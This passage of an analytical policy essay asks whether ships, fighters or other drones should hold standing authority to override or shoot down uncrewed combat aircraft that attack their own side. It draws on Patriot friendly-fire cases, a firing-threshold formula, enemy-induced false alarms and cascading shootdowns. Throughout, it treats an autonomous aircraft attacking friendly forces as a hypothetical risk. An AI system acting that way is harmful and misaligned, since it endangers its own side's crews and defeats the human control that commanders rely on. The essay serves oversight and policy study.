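Ground and naval crews have fired at friendly drones by mistake. A German frigate fired two missiles at a US MQ-9 in the Red Sea, and both missed (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). At the Texas border, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to a border agency (Slayton, 2026, *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser*). Before firing at a rogue CCA, a ship's crew should therefore get confirmation from another source whenever there is time, ideally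 from a pilot who can see the aircraft.

Another uncrewed aircraft could attack the rogue without putting a pilot at risk. It might also be the nearest platform, since CCA are meant to fly in groups. Both US designs have launched missiles, but firing at a planned target on a test range is very different from firing at another CCA in a crowded patrol area. A person would still have to order the attack by radio, and jamming might already have cut the links to both aircraft.

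Smaller interceptor drones are also in service. When a drone crossed Latvia's border on 27 November, Latvia launched an interceptor drone alongside NATO fighters. The interceptor returned to its launch site without establishing where the intruder had come from or whether it had been destroyed (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). One inconclusive flight is weak evidence against using interceptor drones, but it suggests that they need good directions from other sensors.

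The safeguards on a CCA's weapons would also hinder using it against another CCA. A healthy CCA that checks its target's IFF before firing would not fire at the rogue aircraft, and a no-fire area around the tanker would block the shot too.

Engineers could add a way to lift the block for one named aircraft, perhaps requiring a code from someone other than the operator who orders the shot. But an enemy who stole that code, or a fault that triggered the exception, could turn the healthy CCA's missiles on friendly aircraft. Since a fighter pilot or a ship's crew can fire at the rogue without this exception, it seems better to keep the block on the other CCA and use them to report what the rogue does.

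## Should other platforms be given the task?

A destroyer's crew that sees a CCA fire at a tanker may already defend the tanker under existing self-defence rules. Commanders could go further and give another platform a standing task: an order, issued before take-off, to stop any CCA that attacks its own side, if necessary by shooting it down. The argument for doing so rests on four claims:

1. An attack can be over before a commander answers a request for permission to fire.
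2. The safeguards on board can fail along with the rest of the aircraft.
3. Other platforms are often close enough to act.
4. Nobody is on board, so shooting the aircraft down does not kill a crew.

Each claim is true at least some of the time. Together they support giving somebody the authority to fire, but they don't establish who should have it or how sure that party should be before firing.

### The case for a standing task

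The best evidence that permission to fire can come too late involves the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003. The US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, responded by requiring crews to get permission before every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who studied the two shootdowns for the Army, points out in *Patriot Wars* that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote.

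Authority given in advance saves only the time a crew would spend asking for permission. In the illustrative timeline for a shot, asking took 20 of the 95 seconds before launch, but it would become the slowest step if the crew needed two minutes to reach the commander. Advance authority does not help a crew that has not noticed the attack.

The right of self-defence probably makes a standing task unnecessary once the CCA has fired and everyone knows where the missile came from. A standing task could help before that, when a captain faces an aircraft from the same side that answers IFF correctly but has ignored an order to turn away. The captain could know in advance how to treat such an aircraft, so the main benefit may be less hesitation rather than fewer radio calls.

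Some attacks get past onboard locks that are working, including those by a captor with the right codes and those that an operator approved by mistake. This is one answer to the objection that several locks would make an outside shooter unnecessary, since two independent locks that each fail once in a thousand times fail together once in a million. Another answer comes from Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", under which unforeseen failures are rare but inevitable in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another.

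During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 60 Patriot batteries operated while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon panel put the number of possible encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft in the millions. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft were a tiny share of those encounters, but two of the Patriot's 11 engagements.

But this answer applies equally to the remedy, because a destroyer with a standing order to shoot at CCA is another complex armed system that can fail. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre also discusses, a safety valve opened correctly to relieve pressure but then failed to close, and a third of the water in the reactor core escaped. An outside shooter is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes, which depends on how strong the evidence must be before it fires.

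Even when it is within range, a CCA is a poor choice to guard against another CCA with the same software, because the two can share a flaw. People tend to make different mistakes from one another, so Scharre sees human variety as a protection against mass failure. A fighter pilot or a ship's crew is therefore a better choice.

But people are bad at watching for rare events. When an Army general asked for help after the Patriot shootdowns, he described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated system for long periods. An F-22 pilot who had to guard against two wingmen throughout a patrol would probably do it badly and have less attention left for the enemy.

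The task could begin only when the CCA sends a fault code, ignores a command or triggers an alarm, rather than require a continuous watch. The pilot would then have nothing extra to do on an ordinary flight, but would depend on the warning.

### What an empty aircraft is worth

In February 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a 2005 law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use as a weapon against people's lives. The court held that killing innocent passengers and crew to save others would treat the people on board as mere objects and violate their human dignity, even if they had only minutes left to live. It found no such violation when the aircraft was uncrewed or carried only the attackers.

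The judges nevertheless voided the whole provision. They read the constitution as barring the armed forces from using military weapons for this purpose inside Germany, a position the court partly relaxed in 2012.

The ruling concerned peacetime attacks, such as those with hijacked airliners, and does not bind a US destroyer in a war. It is still useful because it separates the moral question from the question of authority. If nobody innocent was on board, the objection based on dignity did not apply, but the minister still lacked the power to give the order. Similarly, a captain has less reason to spare a CCA than a crewed jet, but does not gain engagement authority just because nobody is on board.

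Military writers mostly value an uncrewed aircraft for its usefulness. Trsek notes that a group of autonomous aircraft might deliberately sacrifice one to save the others, which would be entirely unacceptable in a formation of crewed fighters. Klein proposed protecting uncrewed aircraft as essential equipment, but only until industry could produce them in large numbers. On this view, each CCA matters less as the Air Force buys more of them.

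A mistaken shot is much less serious when the target has no crew, but a stray missile or falling wreckage is just as dangerous to other people.

### When firing is worthwhile

We can weigh that cost against the harm of holding fire. Let *p* be the probability that the CCA is attacking, *C* the cost of destroying a sound aircraft, *H* the harm the attack would do, and *e* the chance that firing prevents that harm. We assume that destroying an aircraft that really is attacking costs nothing, because it has no value to its own side in that condition.

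- If the crew holds fire, the expected loss is *pH*.
- If the crew fires, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*. The first part covers a sound aircraft destroyed by mistake, and the second covers an attack that succeeds anyway.

Firing is better when its expected loss is smaller:

(1 − *p*)*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H* < *pH*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*H* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*C* < *peH*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *C* < *p*(*C* + *eH*), so the crew should fire when:

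*p* > *C* / (*C* + *eH*)

Suppose a sound CCA is worth 1, the tanker and its crew are worth 20, and a shot has a 70 percent chance of preventing the attack. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 0.7 × 20), or about 7 percent.

That threshold looks alarmingly low. A crew that fired whenever the probability was just over 7 percent would destroy about 14 sound aircraft for each rogue one. Someone who finds that unacceptable may believe that a mistaken shot does more harm than the loss of the aircraft alone. It probably does, because it also uses up a missile, endangers other aircraft and makes crews less willing to fly with CCA. The next table shows how much the threshold changes when one or two of the assumptions change.

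| Situation | Illustrative change | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---:|
| Shooting at a CCA to protect a tanker | None | 7% |
| The F-22 is close to the CCA | 5 percent chance that the shot also destroys the F-22, worth 20 | 13% |
| The shot comes late | *e* falls to 0.1 | 33% |
| The CCA threatens another CCA | *H* falls to 1 | 59% |
| The suspect aircraft has a pilot | *C* rises to 20 | 59% |
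| Overriding the CCA instead of shooting | *C* falls to 0.02 and *e* to 0.5 | 0.2% |

The threshold falls from 59 percent to 7 percent because the attacking aircraft has no pilot. If the aircraft under threat is also uncrewed, the threshold goes back up, so a standing task should probably cover only attacks that endanger people.

An override requires far less certainty than a missile strike because a mistaken override wastes only a few minutes of a patrol. When the single monitor described earlier raises an alarm, it is right about 1 percent of the time, which is enough to justify an override but not a missile strike.

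A decent override also makes shooting harder to justify. If the crew has time for only one of the two, firing is better when the extra attacks it prevents outweigh the extra harm from its mistakes. With the same figures, that means *p*(0.7 − 0.5) × 20 > (1 − *p*)(1 − 0.02), which holds when *p* is above about 20 percent. Between 0.2 and 20 percent, the override is better.

If there is time for both, the override should come first, partly because the response helps show whether the aircraft is attacking. Suppose that half of all attacking CCA ignore an order to turn away, but only 5 percent of those working properly do, because their links have dropped. An ignored order then raises the probability of an attack from 1 percent to about 9 percent, which is just enough to justify firing. But if waiting for the response has reduced the shot's chance of success from 70 to 50 percent, the probability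 needed to justify firing has also risen to 9 percent, and the cases for firing and holding fire are about equal.

Trsek uses a simpler equation: the risk of using a weapon equals the probability of misidentifying the target multiplied by the consequence. He observes that the only way to eliminate this risk is to use no weapons. With a rogue CCA, holding fire is also risky, and that risk has to be weighed against the risk of firing.

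The formula's weakness is that it depends on *p*, and a crew under pressure cannot tell whether *p* is 5 percent or 10. It works better for commanders deciding beforehand which combinations of evidence should be enough to act on.

### An enemy who causes the alarms

Commanders who work out such a rule have to consider what happens when an enemy learns it. In the example, a shot at a real attacker saves 14 on average, and a shot at a sound aircraft loses 1. Always firing on a particular alarm therefore breaks even at 14 false alarms per real attack.

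Suppose that a year of operations brings one real attack and five false alarms. The rule gains 14 and loses 5, so it is worth having. If an enemy then uses jamming and false signals to cause 20 more false alarms, the rule gains 14 and loses 25. The share of alarms that are real falls from one in six to one in 26. A peacetime test could not have revealed this, because the proportion of false alarms depends partly on how much an enemy benefits from causing them.

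Scharre calls exploiting a system's predictable responses "behavioral hacking". This risk is a serious objection to any standing rule, because a crew can act quickly on such a rule only because it fixes the response in advance.

An enemy can also fool people who decide case by case, so avoiding a standing rule does not remove the danger. But people can become suspicious when three CCAs appear to turn on their own side within an hour. A standing rule therefore needs a limit that forces someone to stop and investigate.

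Financial markets have such limits. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 10 percent within minutes, and automated trading programs at least made the fall worse. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too fast. Defense One (2015) published a proposal for "human circuit breakers" that would stop an autonomous system when it begins to fail.

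The equivalent for a standing task would be authority that lapses after one shot until a commander renews it. The 20 induced alarms would then lead to the loss of one aircraft before somebody had to examine the pattern. The limit would do the most harm if a shared software flaw made several CCA attack their own side at once, because the crew would need permission for the second shot when it had the least time to ask. Limits can also trip too often, as when more than 1,000 circuit breakers tripped on US exchanges on one day in August 2015. A standing task that kept lapsing would be of little use in a long battle.

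### Machines that shoot at each other

A rule that tells armed aircraft to shoot at any aircraft that attacks a friend has an unpleasant property: an aircraft that obeys it looks like one that should be shot. Suppose four CCA (A, B, C and D) all follow this rule:

1. A's software decides, rightly or wrongly, that B has gone rogue, and A shoots B down.
2. C has seen nothing wrong with B. It sees A destroy a friendly aircraft, and shoots A down.
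3. D sees only C's shot, and shoots C down.

Three shots leave only D flying, and C and D have followed their instructions exactly. If each shot triggers *r* further shots on average, and *r* is below 1, the expected total, including the first shot, is 1/(1 − *r*). That is 1.25 shots when *r* is 0.2 and two when *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1 or more, the chain may continue until the aircraft or the missiles run out.

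Something like the first step in such a chain happened in 2003. The day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot's radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died. The pilot was defending himself against a battery from his own side, but a second battery that saw only his missile might have treated him as the attacker.

It would help if the shooter broadcast its target and its authority to fire before each shot, so that everyone nearby knew the shot was deliberate. But jamming might block the message, or an enemy might forge it.

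The stronger answer is to require a person to approve each engagement, which Scharre argues keeps one failure from cascading into many. Human approval makes such a chain of failures less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people can also react to a friendly system's mistake by firing, as the F-16 case shows.

### Whether crews would still trust their wingmen

Pilots may not fully trust drone wingmen even without an order to shoot them down. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) describes a paper by Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank. Penney argues that how well CCA work with people will matter more in combat than their weapons and sensors, and that pilots need to be able to rely on them and keep control in a chaotic battle. An order to prepare to destroy their CCA could make that harder, because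 pilots might keep the aircraft too far away to be useful or interpret every odd turn as the start of an attack.

The counterargument is that pilots will know CCA can fail whatever their orders say, and a rehearsed procedure gives them a response other than keeping their distance. The Patriot incidents also suggest that too much trust can be more dangerous than too little. Hawley says the Army trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it, and afterwards trainees learned to question the system's identification of targets. How pilots would react to a standing task is unknown, but the Air Force could find out in simulators for much less than the price of one CCA.

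### Who answers for the shot

Autonomous aircraft make it harder to apply command responsibility, the principle that commanders answer for failing to ensure lawful conduct by the people under them. Klein imagines an autonomous aircraft attacking friendly troops and asks whether the programmers who wrote the faulty software, the squadron commander, or the senior commander who approved the aircraft's use would be accountable. If another aircraft or ship had the standing task of overriding or destroying it, the same question would also arise for that platform's crew, its commanders and the people who wrote its software.

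Trsek gives the clearest answer, which is that whoever decides how much risk to accept is responsible for the consequences. Responsibility then moves up the chain of command instead of disappearing because software made the decision. Suppose a commander's order lets a destroyer fire on evidence that implies a 10 percent chance of an attack. If the crew follows the order and destroys a CCA that was working properly, the commander who accepted that risk should be held responsible. Trsek was writing about autonomous weapons, but his reasoning also applies to a human crew following someone else's threshold.

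Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, took a compatible position in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Under his seven proposed principles, people can never transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines, and commanders must take "appropriate action" on evidence that an autonomous weapon is not behaving as expected. The principle on commanders comes close to a duty to stop a rogue CCA, but it does not specify what action is appropriate. It requires an investigation only when the weapon has mistakenly attacked noncombatants, which would not normally include a military tanker's crew.

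Investigations have not always worked the way Trsek's theory suggests. After two F-15s destroyed the Black Hawks in 1994, the lead pilot, who had misidentified the helicopters, received immunity for his testimony. His wingman faced 26 counts of negligent homicide, but neither pilot received more than administrative action. After a Patriot shot down the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

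In the Patriot case, the board looked for fault among the people closest to the decision to fire, although much of it lay in training and design. A signed standing order would at least record who accepted the risk and on what evidence. Without one, a captain would have to improvise, and investigators would judge that decision in hindsight. Blurred responsibility is therefore a weak argument against a standing task, as long as a person still decides to fire.

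### Four policies compared

Commanders have four broad options, and all of them leave the existing right of self-defence in place.

| Policy | Who decides to fire | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standing task | Whoever is nearest, under self-defence rules | Gives an enemy no special rule to exploit | Crews have to improvise and may hesitate |
| A human decides each case | A commander, when a crew asks | The commander may know things the crew does not | Too slow for some attacks, and needs a working link |
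| A named crewed platform has authority in advance | That platform's captain or pilot | Saves the time spent asking | Works only if that platform is in range and alert |
| Uncrewed platforms act on their own | Software | Fast, and works without a link | Shared flaws, induced alarms and chains of shots |

There is a reasonable case for not giving other platforms a standing task of overriding or destroying CCA that attack their own side. No CCA is known to have done so, and crews could spend their limited training time on avoiding the ordinary friendly-fire incidents that keep happening. The policy becomes harder to defend once armed CCA fly in large numbers near crewed aircraft.

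If **a human decides each case**, they can reject an alarm for reasons no programmer anticipated. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve more than five, and correctly reported a malfunction. But a tanker's defenders may have only seconds to decide, rather than the minutes Petrov had.

The details of the approval step also matter. Before the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. When the system reported a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the officer had unknowingly given permission to fire, and one battery launched an interceptor. There was no ballistic missile, and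 the interceptor probably homed in on the F/A-18 because it was nearby.

The US military's C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, has a better arrangement. Its software automatically marks off areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. An operator then checks each target and presses a dedicated button to authorise the shot. This is quick because the operator at the controls has the authority to fire.

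Giving **a named crewed platform** authority in advance creates a similar arrangement for a rogue CCA. The destroyer's captain still decides whether to fire, but does not have to find a senior commander first. A sensible order would include these conditions:

- It names the platform that may fire and the CCA it covers, and expires at the end of the patrol.
- It applies only when people are in danger.
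- It requires two kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail together, such as an ignored command and a radar track towards the tanker.
- It requires an attempt at an override, unless there is no time.
- It requires a warning to nearby forces before the shot, if communications allow.
- It allows one shot or salvo, after which the authority lapses until a commander renews it.

The captain could also announce an intention to fire, then fire unless the air defence commander objects. Klein calls a similar arrangement for autonomous aircraft "command by negation". This lets a well-informed commander prevent a mistake, but the captain will still fire if the commander answers too slowly or the link is broken.

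Letting uncrewed platforms act on their own would save a few more seconds. Suppose this raises the chance of preventing an attack from 60 to 70 percent. With the tanker worth 20, that gain is worth 2 for each real attack. If the change causes more than two extra mistaken shots per real attack, it does more harm than good, even before counting any chain of shots that follows.

Scharre warns that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* says the risk of friendly fire at machine speed gives armed forces a reason to keep people involved in the decision as a fail-safe.

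At least 30 countries already have air and missile defences with modes that fire without waiting for approval, and supporters could cite these as a precedent. But those systems defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases, where somebody can physically switch them off, which nobody can do to a CCA in flight.

The CNAS principles would not clearly forbid the policy, because they make continuous human supervision optional once a person has deliberately started a lawful attack. But an order to shoot any CCA that misbehaves during the next six hours is a very loose reading of that principle, since the person giving it does not know whether there will be a target. The Pentagon has been wary of similar delegation before. It successfully tested LOCAAS, a small weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it. Pentagon leaders feared that the weapon would attack the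 wrong targets, particularly on longer missions or over larger areas.

Uncrewed platforms could still help without firing. *Insights for the Third Offset*, a summary from the US research organisation CNA, recommends monitoring for misidentifications as one way to stop autonomous weapons from attacking the wrong targets. A nearby collaborative combat aircraft could do some of that monitoring. Commanders might also let it lock a suspect aircraft's weapons by radio, since such a mild step would need little justification.
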